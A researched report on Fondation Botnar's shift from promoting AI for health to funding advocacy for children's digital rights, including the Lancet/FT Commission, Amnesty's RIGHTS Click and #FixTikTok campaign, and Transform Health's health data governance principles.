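# Fondation Botnar and the digital rights of children and young people

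## From promoting AI for health to arguing for digital rights, 2017 to early 2022

Fondation Botnar is a Swiss grant-making foundation in Basel. It works for the health and wellbeing of young people, whom it defines as those aged 10 to 24, especially in the cities of low- and middle-income countries. According to Fondation Botnar, it began in 2003 to continue the philanthropy of Marcela and Octav Botnar, and at first it mostly made grants to separate projects. Its capital rose sharply in 2015. A year later the board decided to appoint a chief executive and hire a team, according to the foundation's own history. Stefan Germann set up the management office in 2017 and led the foundation until early 2024, according to *Stefan Germann*, a short biography from the University of Lucerne.

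The foundation held CHF 3.3 billion in December 2018, according to Devex's *Fondation Botnar*, and CHF 4.1 billion at the end of 2025, according to its own *Our approach*. Since 2019 it has offered about CHF 70 million a year, which was 2% of its assets at the end of 2022. The OECD's *Fondation Botnar* reports that it spent USD 60.4 million on development in 2022, including both grants and investments.

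In 2017 the foundation also changed its purpose. The World Economic Forum's *Botnar Foundation* describes the new aim as "investing for impact", which meant backing enterprises that could grow and sustain themselves, and funding research into digital innovation. In September 2018 the University of Basel (2018) announced the foundation's largest early commitment, CHF 100 million for a child health research centre run jointly with ETH Zurich. The centre's task was to develop new methods and digital tools for treating children worldwide.

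An undated web page sets out Fondation Botnar's thinking in this period. The foundation argued that AI and data could offer new ways to tackle persistent health, social and economic problems at a scale that earlier methods had never reached. It said that tools had to be safe and reliable, decision-making transparent, and algorithms fair to everyone. It also asked whether new developments rest on human rights and who owns the data. The foundation was therefore already using the language of rights while it was still mainly promoting technology. It wrote that "we" must work together to put safeguards in place, but did not assign a specific duty to any government or company.

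### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

Human rights law does assign duties, and for children the main text is the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the 1989 UN treaty. It has 54 articles, covers everyone under 18 and binds nearly every state. *Governance, Children's Rights, and Digital Health*, by Third, Collin and colleagues, sorts the convention's contents into provision, protection and participation. Provision covers what a child must receive, such as health care and schooling, and protection covers what others must not do to a child, such as exploit or abuse them.

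Children's right to participate is based on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. A child who is able to form a view has the right to express it in all matters that affect them, and the state must give that view due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The article does not give the child a vote or a veto.

The difference between protection and participation matters for technology policy. A law that stops advertisers from profiling children protects them even if nobody has asked a child about it. Participation starts when children have a say in what the law should forbid, or in whether a health app should collect their data at all. Institutions find protection much easier. Third and colleagues observe that governance structures are rarely built to communicate with children, and that even the digital health approach of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gave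 priority to provision and protection and neglected children's role in designing and governing the tools.

The Convention predates the commercial internet. In March 2021 the UN committee that monitors it adopted General Comment 25, which explains how the treaty applies to the digital environment. Among other things, it asks governments to legislate against known digital harms and to make sure every organisation handling children's data respects their rights. The Convention covers only some of the young people the foundation serves, because a 20-year-old has the political rights of an adult but cannot invoke Article 12.

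### Ownership of data and the summit session of 2020

The foundation took up the ownership question in *Responsibly unlocking the potential of data in health*, an article for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency behind the AI for Good summit. The article is undated but invites readers to a session planned for May 2020. The foundation claimed that companies were recording and sharing people's health data under very few rules, that most governments were reluctant to regulate large technology firms, and that the firms themselves resisted systematic responsibility for human rights. It wrote that "ownership of health data must be tackled before equity can be secured".

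The foundation asked for governance structures that would both aid innovation and protect privacy, and it called on the global health community to give young people "real tangible power and influence" over products and policy. It described the problem more sharply than it had on the web page, but its remedy was still vague, because it did not say who should own health data or what an owner could do with them. In the same article, it described its own priority as building digital solutions, "particularly in AI".

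The session took place on 8 September 2020. The account comes from Donovan Müller, a recent high-school graduate who assisted the foundation at the event and wrote it up for the foundation's website. As Müller, in *AI for Good*, tells it, the firmest demands came from the guests:

- Yacine Ndiaye of Young Experts: Tech 4 Health (YET4H), a youth group that the foundation supports, wanted governments to let young people lead on health and technology strategy.
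- Tony Stower of the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children online, argued that platforms treat children as adults and that governments must regulate them.
- Rajat Khosla of Amnesty International saw little prospect of companies regulating themselves and called for standards in international law.
- Meg Davis, an anthropologist at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, warned about people whom data leave out. Governments that wanted to look successful against HIV had failed to count many infected people from marginalised groups.

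Ulla Jasper, the foundation's policy officer, moderated the session. At the end, the foundation committed only to keep "catalysing debate". The session is therefore good evidence of whom the foundation wanted to hear, but not that it had adopted their demands. Amnesty later became a major grantee through the youth campaign RIGHTS Click.

### The Governing Health Futures 2030 Commission

By then the foundation was already helping to pay for a much larger inquiry, a commission of experts that the medical journal *The Lancet* set up with the *Financial Times* in October 2019. Ilona Kickbusch of the Graduate Institute and Anurag Agrawal of the Institute of Genomics and Integrative Biology in Delhi led it, with 17 other commissioners. *The Lancet* regularly convenes such commissions, which have no official powers, but health ministries and UN agencies read their reports. This one published its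 findings in *The Lancet and Financial Times Commission on governing health futures 2030* (Kickbusch, Piselli and colleagues, 2021).

Fondation Botnar was one of five funders, along with the Wellcome Trust, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation and the Swiss and German development agencies. Germann wrote that it had supported the work "from the onset". The foundation and the Commission were also linked through the Commission's policy and youth dialogues, in which the foundation was a partner, and through YET4H, whose members helped draft the Commission's framework for judging whether a country is ready for digital health. None of this shows that the foundation steered the findings, and the Commission took the opposite position on data ownership. But the report is not a fully independent endorsement of the foundation's views.

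Kickbusch and colleagues argued that digital technology had become a determinant of health in its own right, like income or schooling, and that children and young people, whom they defined as everyone aged 25 and under, were the most exposed to it. They emphasised "datafication", the steady conversion of people's lives into data that others can track, analyse and sell. For some children this begins before birth, with pregnancy apps, and continues through smart toys, classroom software and school surveillance. They admitted large gaps in the evidence on how any of this affects health over time, but still argued for precautionary regulation because waiting for the data would leave the harms unregulated.

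#### The youth team and whom it consulted

The Commission's secretariat created a Youth Team in 2020, with money from the Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation. Its work was formally separate from the commissioners'. Its job was to bring youth networks into the inquiry and help them produce their own statement. Brian Li Han Wong, a former youth officer of the Commission, lists the methods: a global survey, focus groups with 12- to 18-year-olds, interviews with groups such as people living and working in humanitarian settings, and a two-part consultation early in 2021. In *Opportunities for youth*, Wong called a dedicated youth team new for commissions of this kind.

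Wilton Park, a British conference centre for international policy, hosted the consultation. According to its *What do youth want to see in the future of health governance?*, selected young people were to write a 3,000-word statement on five themes. Kickbusch and colleagues count 26 youth leaders from 23 networks, representing 22 countries. Becker's Hospital Review's *For future digital health governance, consider the youth* gives 35 participants and 25 organisations, but the Commission's own count is safer to use. The organisations included associations of medical, pharmacy and nursing students, a network of junior doctors, and YET4H. The participants were young adults who belonged to organisations, and many were preparing for health professions. The focus groups were the part of the exercise that deliberately sought out children as the Convention defines them.

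UNICEF's survey in October and November 2020 reached far more people, with 23,435 respondents in 176 countries. Of the respondents, 95% were in low- and middle-income countries, 86% were aged 14 to 29, and 88% used digital technology for some health purpose. That last figure is a poor guide to young people in general, because the survey ran online and, as the Commission acknowledged, missed those without adequate connections. The answers about worries are more useful, with inaccurate health information ranking first and privacy second.

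#### What young people asked for

The youth statement called for digital health grounded in human rights, for the skills and internet access to use it, and for a part in making policy. It also called for protection from commercial exploitation and for openness about how others collect and use young people's health data. Becker's Hospital Review reports that it asked for a "consent culture", in which people opt in to sharing their data.

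Many survey respondents wanted governments and companies to address internet access and the quality of health care before digital tools, and they doubted that governments would act on their recommendations. When asked to imagine digital health in 2030, a good number said they did not know. The Commission took this to mean that many had never thought about it. That fits poorly with Ndiaye's argument at the 2020 session that young people already know the problems and how to solve them. There is still good reason to ask young people, but a few dozen network leaders cannot represent the rest.

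Some of those closest to the process also had doubts about what consultation leads to. Wong, Smith and colleagues, including two members of the Commission's secretariat, wrote in 2021 that others had often argued for youth governance and agency in digital health, but that action had rarely followed.

#### The recommendations

On data and rights, the Commission attached deadlines to most of what it proposed.

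| Deadline | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Governments, under the World Health Organization (WHO) | Agree an international taxonomy of health data, rules for sharing them and technical standards for exchanging them |
| 2025 | All governments | Adopt national strategies for health and digital rights, including rules against online harms to children and young people and transparency requirements for AI in health |
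| 2030 | All governments | Run large civic and digital health literacy programmes |
| 2030 | All countries | Have data institutions such as trusts and cooperatives, with redress for misuse |

On children's rights, Kickbusch and colleagues asked for children to be continually involved in digital health governance, for states and businesses to routinely account for children's needs, and for stronger regulation and remedies. They proposed an ethical framework based on child rights, backed by international standards and periodic assessments of how digital health projects affect those rights.

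The Commission reviewed the digital health strategies of ten African countries with very young populations, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania. None of the strategies specifically considered children or young people in developing technology or managing health data, and none mentioned involving them in writing or monitoring the strategy. Yet all ten countries made child and adolescent health a priority in their general health plans.

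### Ownership or solidarity

The Commission's central idea on data was "data solidarity", which combines giving people more control over their data, making sure its value serves the public, and countering its extraction by powerful companies and states. Kickbusch and colleagues contrast this with an individualised view of privacy, which they argue "overemphasises the idea of individual data ownership" and neglects how far health data are about relationships between people.

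The objection is strong against ownership in the ordinary sense, a right to exclude others and to sell. A person's genome also describes their relatives, and the Commission noted that shared genomes have been used to identify individuals and their families even after names were removed. Epidemic surveillance works badly if each person can withdraw their data. Ownership would also do little to protect a child dealing with a large company. Third and colleagues found that standard terms and consent procedures are impenetrable to children, and a child who legally owned their data would still have to sign it away through those terms.

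The foundation's 2020 article can be read more generously, with "ownership" as loose shorthand for control. Its complaint was about power, and the Commission shared that complaint. On this reading the two disagree about very little, and the harder conflict is between the Commission and the young people it consulted, who wanted to give informed consent before anyone shared their data. Kickbusch and colleagues warned that stressing individual control can create expectations that data systems will not meet, and they pointed to European law, which allows some processing of health data without consent on public health grounds. An opt-in rule for everything would sometimes conflict with a public claim on the data.

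The Commission proposed building institutions that people could trust with the decision. In a data trust, an independent steward decides who gets access, on what terms and for whose benefit. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and control it jointly. Under this proposal, whoever collects data should state the public health goal openly and explain how sharing serves it, and people harmed by a use of data should have somewhere to appeal. The proposal is better developed than ownership but largely untested, and the Commission conceded that the evidence for such models was still poor. Much also depends on who defines the public good.

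### Calling on governments to regulate

Germann's response to the report, *Protecting and promoting young people's futures*, moved the foundation towards the Commission's position. It did not mention ownership. The foundation now wanted a global consultation on health data governance, to work out how health data could benefit the public while protecting individual rights. Germann claimed that research and development in digital health and AI was largely unregulated, and called on governments and technology companies to safeguard children and young people, citing General Comment 25. (He called the comment "recently ratified", which overstates its standing, since a general comment is the committee's guidance on interpreting a treaty, not something states ratify.) He also kept the earlier commitment, ending by calling the foundation "proud to champion" AI and digital technology for young people's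 health.

Six weeks later, Bustreo, Germann and Gilmore (2021) made the argument in *Respecting, protecting, and fulfilling the health and human rights of youth*, a two-page comment in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, published online on 9 December 2021 and in the February 2022 issue. Flavia Bustreo and Germann gave the foundation as their affiliation, and Kate Gilmore gave Harvard's Carr Centre for Human Rights Policy. The title sums up the argument. It takes the standard formula for a state's human rights obligations and applies it to "digital spaces": the state must respect rights by not violating them, protect them against others, including companies, and fulfil them by positive action. This makes the state a duty-bearer, answerable for what happens to young people online, whereas the foundation's early web page had not named any duty-bearer.

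The plainest statement came on 8 February 2022, in an interview with Germann on the development news site Devex. Devex's *Q&A* (2022) belongs to a sponsored series that the foundation paid for, so it is a reliable record of what the foundation wanted to say but not evidence of outside interest in it. Germann claimed that platforms had enjoyed "almost free rein", that many of them run on business models built on addiction, and that immersive technologies would bring more surveillance and advertising too subtle to notice. He argued that individuals could not be left to protect themselves. Governments had to regulate, and young people had to help design both the platforms and the rules, because "we should not leave it to self-regulation of big tech". Khosla had made much the same point about companies at the foundation's session seventeen months earlier, and now the chief executive was making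 it too.

Germann did not name a law, a regulator or a country, and part of the interview is still promotional. Its main example of good use of technology is Safetipin, an Indian project from the foundation's programme on AI-enabled solutions. Safetipin maps how safe people feel in different parts of a city so that officials can, for example, repair the lighting in a dark alley. Germann was more confident about participation than the Commission's survey supports. He said that young people born into the digital age understand what benefits and harms them, and "just need" a platform to be heard.

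## A youth campaign for digital rights: RIGHTS Click, 2022 to 2026

In February 2022 Germann called on governments to regulate technology companies. Three months later, on 18 May, Fondation Botnar (2022) announced that it was funding RIGHTS Click, a six-year programme in which the human rights organisation Amnesty International would campaign for such regulation. The budget was £8.5 million, or about £1.4 million a year, a small part of the foundation's annual giving. Khosla, who had pressed for international standards at the foundation's 2020 session, complained in Amnesty's launch statement that campaigns on children's digital rights still "largely involve adults talking to adults".

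The programme was meant to start in four countries: Argentina, Kenya, the Philippines and Ukraine. Ukraine withdrew in August 2022 because of the Russian invasion. Amnesty had said it would add more countries in the second phase, but Fondation Botnar's current programme page, *RIGHTS Click*, still lists only the other three.

### Germann's reasons for funding it

A week after the launch, Germann (2022) argued in *Protecting the digital rights of children, young adults* that governments and technology executives did not protect children online as they would offline. He wrote that platforms collected young people's data and often sold the data without consent, and that online abuse was damaging their mental health. As in February, he wanted regulation that young people helped to shape.

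He also pointed out that research on how technology affects young people has concentrated on the global north, although roughly nine in ten young people live in low- and middle-income countries. This gap explains the choice of countries better than the general complaint about platforms does, since a funder worried only about weak regulation could have started in Brussels or Washington.

Unlike the foundation, Amnesty also had a team that already dealt with large technology companies and published scorecards on their conduct. Germann named Meta and Twitter as the companies it would hold to account, but the programme's best-known campaign targeted TikTok.

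### From research to campaigns

Germann described two phases. Amnesty would first study the problems and recommend policies, then teach young people about digital risks and their rights and help them put their case to governments and companies. In practice, the order was looser, and some campaigning began early.

The research started with an online questionnaire in October and November 2022, which Amnesty and its partners circulated through their own social media channels. It drew 550 respondents aged 13 to 24 in 45 countries. Amnesty International's *We are totally exposed* (2023) gives figures for the 112 who agreed to publication. Of these, 74% checked their accounts more than they wanted to, and three-quarters found the terms of service hard to understand. People who follow Amnesty online probably worry about privacy more than most, so the percentages are a weak guide to young people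 in general. The survey was more useful for choosing what to research next. Respondents complained of "addictive" design and of algorithms that detect a mental health problem and then recommend more content related to it, and Amnesty promised further research on their concerns under RIGHTS Click.

Germann's example of the education and campaigning work was Digital Disruptors, in which young activists design and run their own digital campaign. Amnesty International's *Digital Disruptors Toolkit* (2019) describes a project of six to 12 months. Amnesty pays for the campaign, runs a week-long workshop to develop it, supports the group throughout, and evaluates the result. Amnesty had piloted the method in Puerto Rico in 2018 and 2019, before the foundation's grant.

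In Kenya it produced Linda Data, Kiswahili for "protect data". Five activists who had never met before the workshop surveyed hundreds of young people, found that unauthorised access to personal data worried them most, and took the issue to university campuses. One of the activists, Christopher Arunga, had found his own photographs and home address online. His account in Amnesty International's *Three young activists on finding solutions to the issues that matter most* (2026) convincingly describes what the group learned, from legislation to logistics. He says they pushed companies and institutions for more accountability, but he does not name one that changed how it handles data. The same article presents Digital Disruptors projects on gun violence in Sweden and on support for LGBTIQ+ young people in Guatemala, so not everything under that name is the work of the foundation's programme.

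Amnesty International Kenya and the Watoto Watch Network also host a RIGHTS Click Alliance of child and youth organisations in Kenya to press for stronger legal protection. There is little sign of that protection yet. In August 2026 Amnesty was still objecting that Kenya's draft AI law had no safeguards specific to children and no mechanism for consulting them.

The largest event was a Global Youth Summit, held in Buenos Aires and online from 13 to 15 April 2024. More than 300 young people took part, according to an earlier version of Fondation Botnar's *RIGHTS Click* page. Amnesty International's *Bâtir une communauté mondiale au service des droits numériques* (2024) reports 20 parallel sessions, half of them led or co-led by young people. Participants worried that medical technology companies were gathering sensitive data without consent. Isaiah Emmanuel Suguitan, a 24-year-old from the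 Philippines, asked why governments and companies did not have to keep medical information confidential, as doctors do. Two teenagers who had campaigned at the UN said that its procedures were made by adults for adults, and that a child's chance of taking part depended on the goodwill of individual partners.

### The Digital Rights Champions

Suguitan was one of the Digital Rights Champions, whom Amnesty International describes as children and young leaders with an interest and expertise in digital rights. An early list has 12 champions from nine countries, with half of the champions from Argentina, Kenya and the Philippines. At least three were under 18. Several of the others were law students or graduates.

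Amnesty profiles the Champions briefly but does not explain how it chose them. Nearly all are listed under one of its national sections, and many were already active there. Abril Perazzini and Mercedes Alvarez Treveset, for example, jointly led the digital rights group of Amnesty Argentina's youth wing. In March 2023, at 17, Perazzini had gone to the UN Human Rights Council to argue for including children in decisions about their digital rights (Abril, 2023, *Children must be part of creating digital future*). The Champions are capable advocates, but they are Amnesty's activists, and a young person who disagreed with Amnesty would be unlikely to be among them.

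It is also unclear what the Champions can decide. Amnesty promised at the launch that young people would "shape every stage" of the programme, and it asks the Champions to keep young people's perspectives at the centre of its design. The strongest example of their influence is the summit, where they helped to plan the strategy and content and were due to lead the campaigning afterwards. This role went beyond giving opinions, but Amnesty does not mention a vote on the budget or on its policy positions. Its own researchers also ran the TikTok investigation, in which young people mostly appear as interviewees.

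### #FixTikTok

The foundation calls the launch of #FixTikTok a "major milestone" for RIGHTS Click. The campaign targets TikTok's "For You" feed, the stream of videos that the app selects for each user largely by tracking what they watch.

#### The research behind the campaign

Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* is one of two reports on TikTok published in November 2023. Amnesty's *Survey on Children and Young People's Experiences on Social Media* confirms that both drew on the 2022 questionnaire, which connects them to the follow-up work Amnesty had promised under RIGHTS Click.

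Amnesty and two technical partners set up 40 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds, 20 in Kenya and 20 in the United States, but the analysis included only 11 of the Kenyan accounts. Each account scrolled for just under an hour a day over ten days. The accounts followed four scripts that simulated different levels of interest in mental health, rewatching videos that matched the script and skipping the rest.

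After five to six hours, almost half the videos served to accounts that showed an interest in mental health were about that topic and, in the researchers' judgement, potentially harmful. That was roughly ten times the volume served to accounts with no such interest. In a sample of 540 videos reviewed by hand, the potentially harmful share rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth.

Researchers also ran one account by hand in each of three countries, and these feeds changed much faster. In the United States, 57% of videos from the twentieth onward, less than three minutes in, concerned mental health problems. In the Philippines, 58% of videos did from the twelfth minute on. The Kenyan feed took 20 minutes to change, but after that 72% of its videos were about mental health struggles.

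The comparison with uninterested accounts is the strongest part of the design, because it links the change in the feed to what the account watched. The three manual accounts are closer to illustrations. Neither test measures how such videos affect children. For that, Amnesty relied on focus groups and interviews with more than 300 people aged 14 to 24 in Kenya and the Philippines, about 180 of whom used TikTok. It recruited some of the Filipino participants through mental health organisations, and acknowledged that this probably raised the number who reported problems. Still, the focus groups and interviews provided original evidence from two of the countries Germann had said researchers neglected.

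#### The demands and TikTok's reply

Amnesty International's petition, *Make TikTok safer for children and young people*, had two main demands: that TikTok stop all targeted advertising to younger users worldwide, as it already had in Europe, and that it stop "hyper-personalising" the feed by default. Users who wanted a personalised feed would have to opt in, after an explanation a child could understand, and would tell TikTok which subjects to show instead of leaving it to infer them from viewing habits. For those who opted in, Amnesty wanted stronger protection against compulsive use and harmful content, including time limits that work.

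TikTok replied to Amnesty International's questions in April and May 2025, in letters published with Amnesty's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People’s Mental Health* (2025). The company rejected the description of its app as inherently addictive and denied collecting "massive amounts" of data to profile people. It called the suggestion that it knows and uses a person's emotional state a "mischaracterization". It said it used machine learning to avoid recommending series of similar videos that could be harmful if seen repeatedly. It also listed safeguards for teenagers, including private accounts by default for under-16s and a 60-minute daily limit for under-18s, which they can extend by entering a passcode.

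Amnesty replied that most of these measures were already in place in 2023, when its test accounts were shown harmful videos, and that they leave children and parents to resist the app's design. TikTok had since let parents block the app at set times and added a full-screen reminder that interrupted under-16s after 10pm. It credits feedback from families and expert advice for its parental controls. Amnesty's reply is still fair on the main point, because none of the new features changes how the feed selects videos.

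TikTok also consults young people through its own Global Youth Council, which grew from 15 to 28 members in late 2024. The company says the council's advice led it to restrict appearance-altering effects for under-18s. If so, the council has influenced a more specific product change than RIGHTS Click has, though the change does not affect TikTok's business model.

#### After the petition

Amnesty tested TikTok's feed again in France. JURIST's *TikTok ‘rabbit holes’ still drive youth towards suicidal content* (2025) describes three test accounts, with controls. According to Amnesty International's *TikTok still steering vulnerable children and young people* (2025), the feed showed them videos that romanticised suicide within three to four hours. The accounts never liked or shared anything. Piotr Sapiezynski, who analysed the results at Northeastern University, said that watching some videos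 and skipping others was enough of a signal.

On 25 November 2025, four young activists, including Perazzini, took the petition and its 170,260 signatures to TikTok's Dublin office, as Hot Press' *Amnesty International petition to change TikTok's harmful design brought to Dublin office* (2025) reported. Amnesty said afterwards that it was still waiting for "concrete steps".

The strongest pressure on TikTok has since come from the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026, on addictive design in February, the protection of minors in July, and the "For You" feed on 6 November (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In November, it found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of drawing users into repeated videos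 about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026), Lisa Dittmer, Amnesty's researcher on children's digital rights, wrote that the findings "closely echo" Amnesty's work. Both describe the same behaviour in TikTok's feed, but this does not show that Amnesty's research prompted the case. Martin reports that the Commission also pointed to TikTok's own risk assessments, which had identified some of the problems. The findings are not final. TikTok can contest them and has called them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the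 findings stand, TikTok faces a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

An EU decision would also not bind TikTok in Argentina, Kenya or the Philippines. The company might change its feed everywhere, but Amnesty says it ended targeted advertising for younger users in Europe and kept it elsewhere. Germann funded the programme partly to correct a bias towards rich countries, but so far the regulatory progress closest to the programme's demands has come in Europe.

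### The foundation's lessons from the first phase

In Fondation Botnar's *Stories of change*, the foundation gives four lessons that shaped its work in 2025:

- Digital risks to young people are growing, which makes collaboration across borders and with varied partners essential.
- Political instability and authoritarian practices are making it harder for young people to be heard.
- Research led by young people helps to guide action and strengthens the case for their digital rights.
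- Programmes need to stay flexible while using the strengths of the organisations involved.

The second is the most substantial because it affects whether the programme's method can work. Teaching young people to lobby their governments depends on those governments being willing to listen, and Amnesty has documented Kenyan authorities using online harassment and surveillance against youth-led protests in 2024 and 2025. The other three could apply to almost any international grant. The foundation decided to continue the partnership, but it does not say which activities worked badly or name a law or company policy that the first phase changed.

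### The dispute over age limits and bans

While Amnesty was asking for safer platforms, more governments were choosing to keep children off them. Australia and Indonesia brought in restrictions, the UK announced a ban for under-16s on 15 June 2026, and more than 40 countries were considering bans, according to Amnesty International's *Global* (2026). Governments cited exposure to self-harm material and adult content, effects on mental health, cyberbullying and grooming. President Emmanuel Macron said France was "leading the way in Europe" with its ban for teenagers, but its highest court then blocked the ban over privacy and freedom of expression.

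Amnesty's own research supports one of the better arguments for bans. If a feed can fill with depressive videos within an hour, and the company has not fixed this two years after seeing the evidence, a government has reason to keep 13-year-olds off TikTok in the meantime, because a redesign depends on the company's cooperation or on years of enforcement.

Amnesty opposes bans as an "ineffective quick fix". Dittmer, Candia and Dhman (2026) made the fullest case for this position in *Children's Digital Rights Need More Than a False Promise of Safety*, published on 19 August 2026. Paloma Candia and Ahmed Dhman are Digital Rights Champions from Argentina and Morocco. The three argue that bans appeal to adult voters but leave the design of platforms untouched, and that they cut children off from community, information and activism. They cite evidence from Australia that children still use the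 banned platforms and face the same harms there. Enforcement requires age checks, which create new trails of personal data that companies and governments can exploit. The three want governments instead to ban manipulative design, protect everyone's privacy, limit state surveillance and involve children in writing the rules.

The argument about age checks is the strongest, because a platform cannot exclude under-16s without finding out who is over 16. Amnesty proposes making platforms safer for all users, so that nobody has to prove their age. Its petition is not entirely consistent with this, since a ban on advertising to younger users also requires TikTok to know roughly who they are. The Australian evidence is weaker support than the article suggests. Some children will evade any ban, but overall use may still fall, and Dittmer and colleagues give no figures on that. Governments could also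 do both, by restricting access now and regulating design as well.

Dittmer and colleagues also object that children are missing from the debate. They write that when a new coalition of states for the protection of children began work at a UN meeting in July 2026, children spoke only in a brief recorded video. The right to be heard in Article 12 makes this a serious complaint, but Amnesty's own spokespeople are not children either. In June it published interviews about bans with five young activists, including Candia, who was 19, and Dhman, who was 20. All five were critical of bans, and all were aged 19 to 23, so none would lose an account under a ban for under-16s. Johanne Fearnley, a 23-year-old Norwegian, raised the most practical concern, which was that many of the people who follow her TikTok videos on human rights are under 16 and a ban would stop her reaching them.

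Fondation Botnar is more guarded than its grantee. It neither endorses nor opposes bans, whereas Dittmer and colleagues call the safety that bans offer a "false promise". The foundation's *Stories of change* says that governments "moved meaningfully towards regulating young people's online lives" in 2025, with measures including age limits, bans and stricter duties for platforms. It says that concerns about mental health and online harm often drove these measures, which set off debates about privacy, expression and participation. It also describes a growing need to reconcile protection with young people's rights to information and a voice.

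## Young people in health data governance, 2022 to 2026

Amnesty's TikTok campaign was about what an app can infer from the videos a teenager watches. Health data often contain more direct information, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a genetic test result. Parents and clinics make the first decisions about a young person's health record, which begins before the young person can agree to it. On its website, Governing Health Futures 2030, the Lancet and Financial Times Commission credits digital technology with improving young people's access to care "from conception to early adulthood", and argues that their views should therefore be a primary consideration in designing tools and policies.

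National laws are hard to apply to such records because the data often cross borders. A clinic may store its files with a foreign cloud company, and a health app's owner may be in a different country from its users. Once data reach a company abroad, a health ministry has little power over what happens to them. Young people also have longer to live with the consequences, since an insurer could still hold a diagnosis from age 12 against someone at 40.

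The foundation has backed a set of principles for governing health data, a youth organisation that advises the coalition behind them, and a research consortium in Geneva.

### The Health Data Governance Principles

Transform Health is a global coalition that promotes the use of digital technology to achieve universal health coverage. In 2022 it launched eight Health Data Governance Principles, which serve three objectives. The first is to protect individuals, groups and communities from harm at every stage of collecting and using data. The second is to get as much health benefit as possible from the data, for society as well as for the patient. The third is to make data equitable, so that they represent everyone fairly and everyone shares in the benefits.

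The first two objectives can conflict, because a record that nobody may reuse is safe but contributes little to medical research. The Principles are voluntary and do not settle such conflicts in law. Organisations endorse them by having a senior executive sign a statement.

The foundation's main public contribution was advocacy. In *Supporting the launch of the Health Data Governance Principles*, Jasper urged others to endorse the Principles and called on policymakers to negotiate a "legally-binding global framework" for health data. Jasper warned against companies extracting data for unethical commercial purposes and insurers using data to discriminate. The article also shows how far the foundation had moved on data rights. In 2020 it wanted to settle ownership first, but Jasper praised the Principles for taking a "solidarity-based approach" rather than an individualistic one. The Commission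 also favored the solidarity-based approach.

### Young people's criticism of the draft

According to Jasper, more than 200 people from over 130 organisations contributed to the Principles through workshops and a public consultation. Before the consultation opened, Wilton Park hosted an online meeting at which 28 young experts reviewed the draft. Dzikunu and Gray report in *Young people call for more decentralised youth consultations on health data governance* that the participants wanted plainer language that would translate easily. The participants also thought the draft did too little to protect users' data and to put patients at the centre of its design, and they wanted it to treat data more clearly as a public good. Citing General Comment 25, they asked for legal protections for adolescents and minors.

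These requests again raise the conflict between individual control and the public use of data. The participants asked for a better balance but did not say what it should be.

Their criticism of the process was more specific. They wanted donors to fund youth-led organisations, which lacked the money to campaign on the Principles. They wanted frequent consultation at local, national and regional level instead of one-off global events. They also wanted training so that young people could explain the Principles to others and hold signatories to them. The meeting itself illustrated the problem, because its participants included people from the WHO, the African Union, Harvard and Yale, who were poorly placed to speak for a teenager using a rural clinic. One of them, Sahil Tandon of YET4H and the Packard Foundation, said that young people "are not homogenous".

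Dzikunu and Gray, who worked for the organisers, do not record a reply. The launched version balances individual and collective interests within each objective, as the participants had asked, but Jasper does not attribute this to them. Transform Health's later work better addresses the complaint about centralisation. By the end of 2025 its youth network had more than 65 youth-led organisations across six national coalitions, according to Transform Health's *2025 Annual Report*, and more than 300 young people had contributed to a call to action on digital health equity.

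### "My Data, Our Health" and national laws

Transform Health also runs a public campaign, "My Data, Our Health", to explain health data governance to people who have never heard of it. In 2025, its events in Ecuador on data rights, ethical use and citizen participation reached more than 2,000 people, and over 1,000 completed a survey. Local groups worked with students and rural communities and sent letters to the Ministry of Health.

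The campaign probably did more for awareness than for policy. Ecuador launched its ten-year digital health policy in December 2024, so the 2025 activities cannot explain it, and Transform Health does not name a decision that the letters or the survey changed. It does report a more tangible result, which is that more than 7,600 people took national courses it helped to develop, including one on health data governance, but these courses were for health professionals.

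In Kenya, the coalition helped the health ministry draft regulations to implement the Digital Health Act of 2023, and the government published the regulations in 2025. They set rules for managing health information and exchanging data, and are meant to protect patients. In Senegal, the coalition briefed 25 members of parliament on a draft digital health law.

By the end of 2025, 13 countries were using Transform Health's support package to review their data laws. The package includes a tool for assessing existing legislation, the Principles and a model law that governments can adapt. The coalition counts this as 770 million people "served", but that figure reflects the size of the countries, and the reviews themselves do not yet protect anyone.

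### YET4H

Young people created and lead YET4H, whose original task was to advise Transform Health on involving young people. It has members from all six WHO regions. Fondation Botnar says in *Young Experts* that over two years YET4H partnered with 13 youth-led organisations in 12 countries on local projects about digital health policy, and gave them resources, training and mentors. This was close to what the 28 reviewers had asked for.

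The projects' achievements are hard to assess because the foundation does not name the 13 organisations, describe any individual project or identify a policy that changed as a result. The Ecuadorian campaign gives some idea of what local work on health data involves, but Transform Health presents it as the work of its national coalition and does not credit YET4H.

In 2025 Transform Health absorbed YET4H as its youth engagement initiative and set up a six-member Youth Council. Young representatives also have seats on the coalition's Executive Committee and take part in seven technical committees and working groups. The executive seats matter most because that committee runs the coalition. The Youth Council is meant to "influence decision-making", which could mean anything from a vote to an occasional meeting, and the coalition does not explain how it chooses the council's members.

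There is a good case for the merger. A small youth group that depends on project grants can disappear when the grants end, whereas a youth council inside a coalition of 230 partners has staff and a place in the coalition's structure. But YET4H loses some independence by merging. A separate organisation can criticise the coalition in public, as the young reviewers did with the draft Principles, and an internal council may find that harder. YET4H was never fully separate, though, because its role from the start was to advise the coalition.

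An evaluation that Transform Health commissioned of its national work found the coalition credible and good at bringing people together, but recommended that it better document how marginalised groups affect the content of policies as well as the process. Young people's effect on content is also unclear. Caesar Kaba Kogoziga, the coalition's youth policy officer, argued at a ministerial breakfast in 2025 that the lack of common African rules on health data stops young innovators from expanding across the continent. Transform Health already wanted such rules, so his speech is better evidence that young people are conveying the coalition's message than that they are changing it.

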